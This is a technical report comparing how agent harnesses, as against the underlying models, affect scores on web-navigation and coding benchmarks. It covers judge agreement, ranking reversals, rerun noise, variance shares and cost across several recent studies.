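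WebArena-Pro combines programmed checks with a model judge. Each task has a short list of human-written criteria, and an agent must meet all of them to succeed. Some criteria concern the outcome and others the agent's actions. For example, in a task to create a file about a client meeting, the agent must have viewed a certain chat history and typed the file's name, and the file must exist with the right content.

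Kerboua and colleagues assign one or more graders to each criterion. If the expected result is unambiguous, such as an exact name in the answer, a programmed check decides alone. Otherwise, the graders assigned to the criterion take their turns in this order:

1. A program checks the site's stored data, or looks for required text in the final answer.
2. A second program looks for patterns in the addresses the agent visited and the actions it took.
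3. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, reads the record of the run and makes the final decision.

The criterion passes as soon as one grader accepts the solution. Later graders can accept a correct solution that earlier ones rejected, but they cannot overturn a wrong acceptance. This reduces false negatives but risks more false positives.

Criteria about actions can still favour some harnesses. A coding agent might prepare the client-meeting file on its own computer and upload it with the right name. The file would meet the criteria for the outcome, but the agent would never have typed the name into the website. The language model would then probably have to decide whether to accept the different route.

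To test the judge, Kerboua and colleagues had people label the criteria for 300 runs, 50 from each of six models. They then measured how often three candidate judges agreed with the human labels. The table shows the results for two of them, in percent.

| Model that produced the runs | Qwen3.6-27B as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
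| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 87.7 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 83.1 | 89.2 |
| All | 89.5 | 90.5 |

The third candidate, Kimi 2.6, matched human judgments 90.6 percent of the time. Kerboua and colleagues chose Qwen because it did nearly as well, costs little, and has open weights that will not change. Judging the coding agents on 300 tasks cost less than $4.

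An agreement rate of 89.5 percent per criterion is less reassuring for whole tasks, which had about 2.6 criteria each in this test. If the model judged every criterion and its errors were independent, about a quarter of the tasks would contain at least one wrong decision (1 − 0.895^2.6). The actual share of wrong task results should be lower, because programs check some criteria instead of the model, and a single error does not always change whether a task passes.

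The differences between the rows matter more for rankings. With about 130 criteria per model, the gap between 96.9 and 83.1 percent is unlikely to be due to chance, so the judge seems to be more reliable on some models' runs than on others. Each of the two judges in the table also agreed with people less often on its own model's runs than the other judge did. This could reflect a preference for its own output, but the differences are only six to eight criteria, and agreement rates don't show whether the judge was too generous or too strict.

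The test also leaves out the four models that Kerboua and colleagues ran only in coding harnesses, including GPT 6.1 Sol in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. Unlike GenericAgent's runs, these include shell commands and local files alongside the browser actions. The judge could be more lenient or stricter with them, and the published agreement rates do not show which.

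## The same models in BrowserGym and in other web harnesses

Most web-agent papers test several models in one harness or one model in a new harness. To find out whether the harness changes the models' ranking, researchers have to run at least two models on the same tasks in at least two harnesses. The most useful web results of this kind come from WebChoreArena and a large evaluation project at Princeton.

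### Five models on WebChoreArena

Miyai and colleagues ran five models on all 532 WebChoreArena tasks, once in AgentOccam and once in their BrowserGym harness. The success rates are in percent.

| Model | AgentOccam | BrowserGym harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 3.4 | −3.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.5 | 23.1 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5 | 36.8 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.1 | 37.4 | +6.3 |
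| GPT-5 | 45.1 | 48.3 | +3.2 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are out of date and their ranking is more interesting. The five models rank in the same order in both harnesses, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 swap places.

However, the harness affected the models differently. GPT-4o solved 36 tasks in AgentOccam and 18 in the BrowserGym harness, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 34 more in the BrowserGym harness than in AgentOccam. Claude's lead over GPT-4o was therefore 24.3 points in AgentOccam and 34.0 in the BrowserGym harness. If we treat the four results as independent samples, this difference of 9.7 points is about three times its standard error. It is better evidence of an interaction between model and harness than the reversal is, although Claude ranked above GPT-4o in both harnesses.

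### Settings that changed with the harness

Miyai and colleagues kept the tasks, judge, site tips and step limit the same across harnesses, but the model settings below changed with the harness. Temperature controls how random the model's output is, and the output limit is in tokens per reply.

| Model | AgentOccam | BrowserGym harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | temperature 0.5, limit 128,000 | temperature 0.1, limit 2,000 |
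| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | temperature 0.95, limit 4,096 | temperature 0.1, limit 2,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini's defaults | temperature 0.1, limit 8,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | temperature 1.0, default limit | temperature 1.0, limit 8,000 |
| GPT-5 | temperature 1.0, default limit | temperature 1.0, limit 8,000 |

Claude Sonnet 4 ran at the same temperature in both harnesses, but Gemini 2.5 Pro probably did not. If Gemini works better at its default temperature than at 0.1, that alone would make it look stronger in AgentOccam and could reverse the two models' ranking without any effect from prompts or actions, but nobody has tested this.

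Evaluators also choose which version of a model to run. Miyai and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o because another agent's developers had found that later versions tend to answer too early.

How much a model reasons before acting can affect its score more than any harness difference in the main table. On a subset of 102 tasks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 17.4 percent at the low reasoning setting to 52.2 percent at the default setting on calculation tasks, and from 5.6 to 44.4 percent on Massive Memory tasks. A reader who compared a low-reasoning run in one harness with a default run in another could easily mistake this gap for a harness effect.

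### Testing the reversal

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 5.4 points in AgentOccam and trails by 0.6 in the BrowserGym harness, where the gap is only three tasks. The interaction is the change in the lead:

interaction = 5.4 − (−0.6) = 6.0 points

Whether chance could produce this depends on the uncertainty of each score. If an agent solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Gemini in AgentOccam, p is 0.365 and n is 532, so the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. The other three scores have almost the same standard error.

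The interaction combines all four scores, so their squared standard errors add up:

√(2.1² + 2.0² + 2.1² + 2.1²) ≈ 4.1 points

The 6.0-point interaction is therefore about 1.4 times its standard error. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 14 points. If the true interaction were zero, chance would produce a change at least this large about one time in seven. These figures overstate the evidence, because we picked this pair out of ten after seeing that it had swapped places.

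A true reversal also requires each model to be better in one of the harnesses. Gemini's lead in AgentOccam is nearly twice its standard error of 2.9 points, but Claude's lead in the BrowserGym harness is only a fifth of its standard error. The results would look much the same if Gemini were clearly better in AgentOccam and the two models were equally good in BrowserGym.

The calculation treats the four results as independent, but all four come from the same tasks. Task-by-task results would allow a better test. For each task, one would subtract Claude's result (1 or 0) from Gemini's in each harness, then subtract the BrowserGym difference from the AgentOccam difference. The average over all tasks would still be 6.0 points, but the standard error would come from how much the per-task values vary. Tasks so easy or so hard that all four runs agree would add nothing to that variation.

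The number of tasks that only one of two models solves can change the conclusion of a comparison. In AgentOccam, Gemini solved 194 tasks and Claude about 165, a difference of 29. If their successes were unrelated, there would be about 239 tasks that only one of them solved, and Gemini's lead would be 1.9 times its standard error (29/√239). If there were only 69 such tasks, 49 solved by Gemini alone and 20 by Claude alone, the same lead would be 3.5 times its standard error (29/√69). The published percentages are consistent with both cases.

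Another dependence works in the opposite direction. Miyai and colleagues created the tasks by filling in 117 templates, each about 4.5 times on average. An agent that misunderstands a template will probably fail all the tasks made from it. In the extreme case, where all tasks from a template succeed or fail together, the benchmark has only 117 independent observations and the standard error of one score rises from 2.1 to about 4.5 points. A proper test would therefore compare results task by task and group them by template.

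### Tasks that span several sites

Most of Claude Sonnet 4's gain in the BrowserGym harness comes from a small part of the benchmark, the 65 tasks that require working on more than one website. Claude solved 3.1 percent of them in AgentOccam and 38.5 percent in BrowserGym. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of solved tasks.

| Model | One site (467 tasks), AgentOccam | One site, BrowserGym | Several sites (65 tasks), AgentOccam | Several sites, BrowserGym |
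|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 103 | 5 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 186 | 173 | 8 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 163 | 174 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 226 | 234 | 14 | 23 |

Of the 34 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 gained, 23 were cross-site. Gemini gained 15 cross-site tasks but lost 13 single-site ones, so its overall score barely changed. On single-site tasks alone, three of the five models did better in AgentOccam.

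The cross-site tasks explain much less of the reversal than of Claude's gain, because both models gained on them. Gemini's lead over Claude shifted by 32 tasks between the harnesses, with cross-site tasks accounting for 8 and other tasks for 24.

AgentOccam's lack of tab actions is a likely cause of its poor cross-site results, but Miyai and colleagues did not test this explanation. The harnesses also differed in the help available for these tasks. The BrowserGym prompt included the address of a page listing the account names and passwords for all the sites. AgentOccam instead received an extra action, `go_home`, that leads to a page with links to the other sites. An agent that reached the second site but could not log in would fail even if it had tabs.

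The tasks are feasible, since human participants, who attempted one task per template, solved 57.1 percent of the cross-site tasks they attempted. Adding tab actions to AgentOccam and rerunning the 65 tasks with and without the password page would show which difference matters.

All five models, however, solved more forum tasks in AgentOccam than in the BrowserGym harness, by four to nine tasks out of 91. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but five differences in the same direction are less likely to be. The overall comparison between the harnesses therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains.

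### GPT-5 in four harnesses

Miyai and colleagues also tested two other harnesses, OpenHands and ColorBrowserAgent. ColorBrowserAgent is designed for long browser tasks. These are GPT-5's success rates in percent.

| Harness | Shop | Back office | Forum | Code hosting | Several sites | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserGym harness | 43.6 | 61.4 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 35.4 | 48.3 |
| ColorBrowserAgent | 60.9 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 53.5 | 23.1 | 47.9 |
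| AgentOccam | 56.4 | 43.9 | 53.8 | 41.7 | 21.5 | 45.1 |
| OpenHands | 31.6 | 30.3 | 26.4 | 48.8 | 20.0 | 33.1 |

The three overall scores are within 3.2 points of each other, but the scores on particular kinds of task differ much more. ColorBrowserAgent beat the BrowserGym harness by 17.3 points on shop tasks and trailed it by 17.8 on back-office tasks, so the overall scores are a poor guide to performance on either kind.

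OpenHands is clearly behind overall, but it matched the BrowserGym harness exactly on the code-hosting site. This exception could be because OpenHands started as a harness for software work. It also condenses earlier observations to save space, which might hurt its results on tasks where the agent must remember every review or order. The paper does not distinguish between these possibilities. It also describes the website tips only for the BrowserGym harness and AgentOccam, so OpenHands may have worked without them.

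### WebArena-Pro

In November 2026, Kerboua and colleagues found that coding harnesses were a good choice for web tasks on WebArena-Pro, although the OpenHands result might suggest otherwise. They ran eight models in GenericAgent and five in coding harnesses, all on the same 300 tasks.

| Harness | Model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.0 |
| GenericAgent | Qwen 3.6 27B | 13.0 |
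| GenericAgent | Qwen 3.8 27B | 15.7 |
| GenericAgent | Gemma 4 26B | 22.3 |
| GenericAgent | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 23.7 |
| GenericAgent | Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3 |
| GenericAgent | Gemma 4 31B | 30.3 |
| GenericAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro, native audio and video | 30.3 |
| OpenCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 55.7 |
| OpenCode | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7 |
| Codex | GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3 |
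| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3 |

Every agent in a coding harness beat every agent in GenericAgent, but most of the models in the coding harnesses are also newer or larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model that ran in both kinds of harness. It scored 17.7 points higher in OpenCode than in GenericAgent. That difference is about 4.5 times the standard error for independent samples, so chance does not plausibly explain it.

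Native audio and video do not explain the gap either. In a separate run, GenericAgent used transcripts and still frames, as OpenCode did, and Gemini scored 29.3 percent. The breakdown by task type also supports this.

| Tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro in GenericAgent (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenCode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One site (204) | 35.8 | 52.9 |
| Several sites (96) | 18.8 | 37.5 |
| Text and images only (221) | 26.2 | 47.5 |
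| Audio or video (79) | 41.8 | 49.4 |

OpenCode's advantage was smallest on the audio and video tasks, where GenericAgent had the richer input, and largest on tasks that need neither audio nor video. It was about the same on single-site and cross-site tasks. On WebChoreArena, by contrast, the choice between AgentOccam and BrowserGym mattered most on tasks involving several sites.

The step budget may account for part of OpenCode's lead. Kerboua and colleagues allowed every agent 50 browser actions per task, but did not count some of the coding agents' observations, such as searches within the page, and those agents could also use a shell and local files. In GenericAgent, 52.2 percent of failed runs reached the limit, compared with 14.5 percent in the coding harnesses. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 224 tasks in GenericAgent, and 155 of those runs ended at step 50. A larger budget would probably have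 helped it, though not in any runs where it was stuck in a loop.

Kerboua and colleagues do not credit the results to either the models or the harnesses alone. They point out that an equal number of steps does not mean equal resources, because the agents differ in how many tokens they use, how often they look at the page, how long they take and which tools of their own they have. The researchers recommend controlled comparisons across harnesses and repeated runs.

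The two Claude results differ in both model and harness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 25.3 percent in GenericAgent, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62.3 percent in Claude Code, a difference of 37 points. If Claude had gained as much from a coding harness as Gemini did, about 18 points would be due to the harness and 19 to the newer model. This split is only a guess, because it assumes that the harness effect is the same for both models and that Claude Code is as good as OpenCode. The first assumption may not hold, since the effect of switching harness on WebChoreArena ranged from −3.4 to +6.3 points depending on the model.

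The cost figures have the same problem. Running Claude Opus 4.7 in GenericAgent cost about $800, or more than $10 per solved task, while Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code cost $386, or about $2 per solved task. These totals depend on token prices and the reuse of stored prompts as well as on the design of the harness.

The results for OpenHands on WebChoreArena and OpenCode on WebArena-Pro show that "coding harness" is too broad a category to predict web performance. The two experiments used different models, sites and browser tools. Running both harnesses with the same model on the same benchmark would separate the effects of some of these differences.

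### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The clearest reversal on web tasks comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which reports 21,730 task attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The benchmarks cover web navigation, coding, scientific research and customer service.

The project's own software launches the runs on hundreds of virtual machines, records every model call and tracks the cost. Kapoor and colleagues call this software a harness, but the prompts and actions come from separate agent programs they call scaffolds. Those scaffolds correspond to what this report calls harnesses. A scaffold only needs a function that takes in tasks and returns answers, so researchers can swap it without rebuilding the benchmark. The team ran most configurations only once because repeats were too expensive.

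For web tasks, the main comparison uses Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Ten model configurations ran in both SeeAct, a harness that works mainly from screenshots, and Browser Use, which Miyai and colleagues had left out because of its output format. "High" and "low" refer to the amount of reasoning, and the figures are success rates in percent.

| Model | SeeAct | Browser Use | Difference |
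|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 32.0 | −10.3 |
| o3 | 39.0 | 29.0 | −10.0 |
| o4-mini, high | 32.0 | 20.0 | −12.0 |
| o4-mini, low | 31.7 | 18.3 | −13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7 | 40.0 | +3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high | 36.7 | 39.3 | +2.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3 | 38.3 | +10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 30.3 | 39.3 | +9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3 | 36.3 | +6.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7 | 29.0 | +2.3 |

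GPT-5 is the best model in SeeAct but ranks below all four Claude configurations in Browser Use. The two harnesses have similar average scores across the ten configurations (33.4 and 32.2 percent), but some models' scores differ by 10 points or more between them.

The same test gives stronger evidence here. GPT-5 solved 17 more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 in SeeAct but 24 fewer in Browser Use. That is a shift of 41 tasks, or 13.7 points, with a standard error of about 5.6 points assuming independent samples. Chance would produce a shift this large less than 2 percent of the time. The reversal also fits a wider pattern: all four configurations of OpenAI's reasoning models scored at least 10 points lower in Browser Use than in SeeAct, while the other six configurations scored higher.

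Kapoor and colleagues describe the pattern by company, with Claude models doing better in Browser Use and OpenAI's models in SeeAct. But in their table, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without a reasoning mode, gained 6 points in Browser Use. The difference may therefore depend more on how the tested reasoning models handle Browser Use's prompts or reply format than on which company made them. The experiment does not isolate the cause, because the harnesses differ in many ways at once.

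The size of the differences is somewhat uncertain. The websites are live, so pages could have changed between runs, and the table lists the best run for each combination, which favours combinations that ran more than once. Neither problem easily explains why the models split into two such consistent groups.

A harness's instructions can also conflict with a benchmark's. AssistantBench tells the agent to return an empty answer if it cannot find the information, but Browser Use told the agent to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models therefore returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their accuracy.

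### Larger gaps on coding tasks

Kapoor and colleagues found much larger gaps on coding tasks, where they compared specialized harnesses with their own general one. For 50 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the specialized harness was SWE-Agent, which has its own commands for reading and editing code.

| Model | SWE-Agent (%) | General harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, high | 54 | 46 |
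| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54 | 42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 12 |
| o4-mini, low | 54 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44 | 2 |
| o3 | 46 | 0 |

Of the 12 model configurations that ran in both harnesses, 11 did better in SWE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini both scored 54 percent in SWE-Agent, but in the general harness Claude solved seven times as many tasks as o4-mini (21 versus 3).

Because o3 solves 23 tasks elsewhere, its score of 0 out of 50 suggests a fault in its connection to the general harness more than a lack of ability. The harness worked at least partly with o3, though, because together they solved 22.2 percent of CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The problem could lie in how the harness edits or submits code, but the published scores do not show where the runs went wrong.

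On CORE-Bench Hard, models scored higher in the specialized harness than in the general one in 9 of 12 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1 percent in the specialized harness and 35.6 percent in the general one, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning did better in the general harness, scoring 37.8 percent compared with 24.4 percent. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so a few of these differences could be due to chance.

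Kapoor and colleagues also found that one customer-service harness, from the benchmark's official repository, was showing models examples from the test. The team had spent about $1,000 on runs before an automated search of the logs revealed the leak, and they discarded the results. Without the logs, they might have attributed the inflated scores to a well-designed harness.

### Published WebArena scores

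Readers who cannot run their own experiment usually collect scores from different papers, but these scores rarely include matched comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier results on their nine benchmarks and found that only two had results for four or more of the selected models in the same harness.

Guo and colleagues gathered published WebArena scores for their June 2026 survey. The table shows some of their entries, in percent. A dash means they list no BrowserGym score.

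| Model | Lowest score in a harness | Highest score | Score in BrowserGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4 | 20.2 | 33.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 54.6 | 31.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 52.1 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.2 | 71.6 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 71.2 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.3 | 74.3 | – |

In BrowserGym, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.2 percent, almost 20 points more than GPT-4o, a model from 2024. But GPT-4o scored 54.6 percent in a different harness, WebOperator. Comparing only that score with Gemini 3 Pro's BrowserGym score would rank GPT-4o above the much newer model.

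The scores do support the claim that the system around a model can make a large difference. Chance is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's range of 19.2 to 54.6 percent on 812 tasks. The scores also show that a WebArena agent built on GPT-4o can solve at least 54.6 percent of the tasks under the conditions of the paper that reported that result.

The harness's share of the range is much harder to determine because, as Guo and colleagues warn, the entries also differ in prompts, search budgets, retry rules and training data. They report an even wider range for GPT-4o, 41.5 points, because they start from a "model only" score of 13.1 percent. "Model only" seems to mean a simple baseline agent, since the "model only" score for GPT-4 Turbo, 16.5 percent, is the score Yang and colleagues reported for WebArena's own agent.

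Other ranges in the survey do not isolate the effect of the harness. Scores for the Qwen3.5 family run from 3.1 to 41.5 percent, but most or all of that range reflects differences between the models, whose BrowserGym scores fall steadily from the largest to the smallest. Llama 3.1 8B rises from 5.6 to 48.5 percent in AgentSymbiotic, where large and small models work together, so a larger model may account for part of its success.

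The width of a range also depends on how many teams have published results. GPT-4o-mini has only one entry, which is too few to show how much its score depends on the harness. GPT-4o was a popular choice for new web agents, and developers tend to publish a harness when it beats earlier ones. GPT-4o's highest score is therefore the best of many attempts, some of them probably tuned on WebArena.

The BrowserGym column is the best part of the table for comparing models, because the environment interface is the same throughout. But researchers added these results at different times, possibly with different prompts and model settings. Model labels can also be unreliable. The survey lists 23.5 percent for GPT-4, but Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues give the same figure for an older version of GPT-4o. If both refer to the same run, the 7.9-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in this column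 is between two versions of GPT-4o.

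## How large harness effects are beside model differences and chance

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues argued that on long tasks the harness often affects an agent's score more than the model does. In October, Liu and Han found that switching harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the same harness. Both papers report controlled experiments on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so the disagreement must come from the models, the harnesses or how each paper accounts for chance. Most of the other evidence also comes from coding agents.

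### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and to models of similar ability. They express it in terms of variance, the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean. If every model runs in every harness, the variance of the scores B(M, H) has three parts:

Var(B) = variance of the models' averages + variance of the harnesses' averages + interaction

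A model's average is its mean score over all the harnesses, and a harness's average is its mean over all the models.

The experiment used 100 tasks and three versions of a coding harness. The minimal version keeps the whole history, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool. The improved version shortens old steps, looks up relevant ones, explains errors in a fixed format and retries. The full version also makes the model check its work at every step, detects loops and can return to an earlier checkpoint. Each pairing ran twice, and the table shows the average success rates in percent.

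| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Zhang and colleagues call the variance of a row HV, which measures how much one model's scores vary across harnesses. MV is the variance of a column, which measures how much the models' scores vary within one harness. GLM-5.1's scores have a mean of 58.2, and their squared distances from it are 32.1, 2.8 and 53.8, which average to an HV of 29.6 squared points. Average HV is 18.48 and average MV is 2.37, which gives the paper's headline ratio of 7.80.

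Model rankings in the grid also change between harnesses. Comparing each of the three model pairs across each of the three harness pairs gives nine comparisons, and the models swap places in six of them. For instance, GPT-5.4 leads GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points in the minimal harness but trails it by 2.0 in the full one.

HV and MV both include the interaction, so their ratio is not the ratio of the formula's first two terms. Calculated from the nine scores, the three terms are 16.7 squared points for the harnesses, 0.6 for the models and 1.8 for the interaction. Most of the harness effect is therefore an improvement that all three models share, which cannot reverse a ranking.

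Zhang and colleagues' choice of models and harnesses made a high ratio of harness effects to model effects likely. They picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and built the harnesses to differ. They do not claim that their ratio of 7.80 applies elsewhere.

### Testing the reversals against rerun noise

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between repeated runs of the same setup. They ran three models in two coding harnesses, at two temperature settings, ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same setup were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation of a single run was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Two runs of a task often diverged within the first few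 percent of their text and then followed different solutions.

The standard deviation of a score from 100 tasks is √5 times that of a score from 500, which puts it at about 1.6 to 4.0 points for one run. Zhang and colleagues averaged two runs per cell, which divides the standard deviation by √2, but subtracting one cell's score from another's multiplies it by √2, so the two factors cancel. A gap between two models in the grid must therefore be at least 3 to 8 points to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 95 percent level.

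Eight of the nine gaps between models are 3.0 points or smaller. The exception is GLM-5.1's 5-point lead over Kimi K2.6 in the full harness. A convincing reversal needs two convincing gaps in opposite directions, and none of the six reversals has them. Rerun noise alone would give three equally good models an average MV of roughly 0.8 to 5.4 squared points, which includes the observed 2.37.

The evidence for the harness effect is much stronger. Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised the three scores by 8.5, 8.5 and 13.0 points, and every model improved at both steps.

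The paper's own reruns suggest less noise. The two runs of each cell never differ by more than one point, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 for a single run. If that figure is right, a gap of just over 1 point is convincing, and so are three of the six reversals. But even with the smallest standard deviation Bjarnason and colleagues found, nine pairs of runs would agree this closely only about one time in a thousand. These models' scores may vary unusually little between runs, or the two runs may not have been fully independent.

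Rerun noise doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. A reversal that recurs when these 100 tasks are rerun could still disappear on another 100.

### Changing the harness compared with running it again

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, repeated many of the runs, and counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in the other. These are the median results on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

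| What changed between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 |
| The harness | 13 |
| The model | 26 |

A harness can change the results of individual tasks without changing the overall score. Thirteen percent of 45 tasks is about six. If three of those go from pass to fail and three from fail to pass, the score stays the same, but if all six go from pass to fail, it drops by about 13 points.

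Liu and Han checked whether a harness kept winning the same tasks. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which exactly one of two harnesses solved a task in each round. The same harness won both times in 5 cases and the winner changed in 7, which is about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models in the same harness, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model's wins are more repeatable than a harness's.

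Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out a large effect, since they would reveal a real 13-point difference only about half the time. Four of the models also ran on another 445 tasks, which provide better evidence. In eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the 90 percent interval excludes a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

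One of these comparisons shows how a single run can mislead a team into reporting a harness effect. In the first round, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, its score was 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both rounds, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

A few pairings of model and harness produced large differences. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the hard tasks in both runs with OpenCode, but only 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent. On the larger set, OpenCode came last with Qwen3.8-27B, whose cut-off replies it did not continue, so it looks best or worst depending on the model.

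Cost varied more consistently than success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost less than 10 percent more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But the harness with the shortest prompt is not always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens.

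### Shares of variance on SWE-Bench Pro V2

An experiment in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues even more directly. Three open-weight models each attempted 642 repaired software tasks once in each of three harnesses. Pi and OpenCode have separate tools for reading and editing files, while mini-SWE-agent has only a command line. Success rates are in percent.

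| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

In one analysis, the task accounts for 31.7 percent of the variance, the model for 2.65 percent, the harness for 0.29 percent and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36 percent. The other 65.0 percent is variation between runs of the same task. Because each combination was run only once, this remainder includes both chance and any tendency of a particular harness to suit a particular task.

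These percentages describe single pass-or-fail outcomes, whereas Zhang and colleagues analysed averages over 100 tasks, in which most of the variation between tasks and runs cancels out. The effect is therefore larger than a share of 0.29 percent suggests. The harness averages in the table range from 92.2 percent for Pi to 95.2 percent for OpenCode, and a 3-point difference would matter to many buyers.

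The two experiments can be put on the same scale. The average success rate in Zhang and colleagues' grid is 58.1 percent, and a single outcome at that rate has a variance of 0.581 × 0.419, or about 2,430 squared percentage points.

| Share of variance in single outcomes (%) | Zhang and colleagues' grid | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| Model | 0.02 | 2.65 |
| Interaction | 0.07 | 0.36 |

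The model shares differ by a factor of more than 100, compared with a little over two for the harness shares, so most of the apparent conflict comes from how much the chosen models differ.

Dan and colleagues also found that some harnesses interfered with the grading. Pi and OpenCode set up a different version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript code, than the grader uses. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with the harness's version, and the rebuilt component crashed the grader. All 13 runs count as failures, although the repairs may have been correct.

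Thirteen runs out of 5,778 hardly affect the averages, but they matter for close rankings. Kimi K3 beats GLM-5.3 in two harnesses and trails it by four tasks in Pi, 616 to 620. Kimi lost five runs in Pi to the crash, and GLM lost two. If all seven had passed, Kimi would have trailed by one task instead of four.

### An average that hides opposite effects

Model developers also sell harnesses tuned for their own models, and many users assume that a model works best in its native harness. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this assumption on 80 private coding tasks, with two runs each. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent software, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's, and both ran in deepagents, a neutral harness.

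Neither native harness had a clear advantage. Claude solved 48.8 percent of the tasks in its native harness and 50.0 percent in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6 percent in its native harness and 54.4 percent in the neutral one. But the intervals are wide, and Claude's results are consistent with anything from a 10-point disadvantage for the native harness to a 7.5-point advantage.

Claude's average combines two quite different results.

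| Tasks | Native harness (%) | Neutral harness (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing software (61) | 37.7 | 46.7 | −9.0 |
| Programming contest problems (19) | 84.2 | 60.5 | +23.7 |

Weighted by the number of tasks, −9.0 and +23.7 average out to −1.25 points. A benchmark with more contest problems would have shown a clear native advantage. When Arjmandi shuffled the task labels at random, a contrast this large appeared with probability 0.003. But Arjmandi chose this split from several possible ones after seeing the results, so the pattern needs to be tested in a new experiment. GPT-5.5 did not show the pattern because it solved every contest problem in both harnesses.

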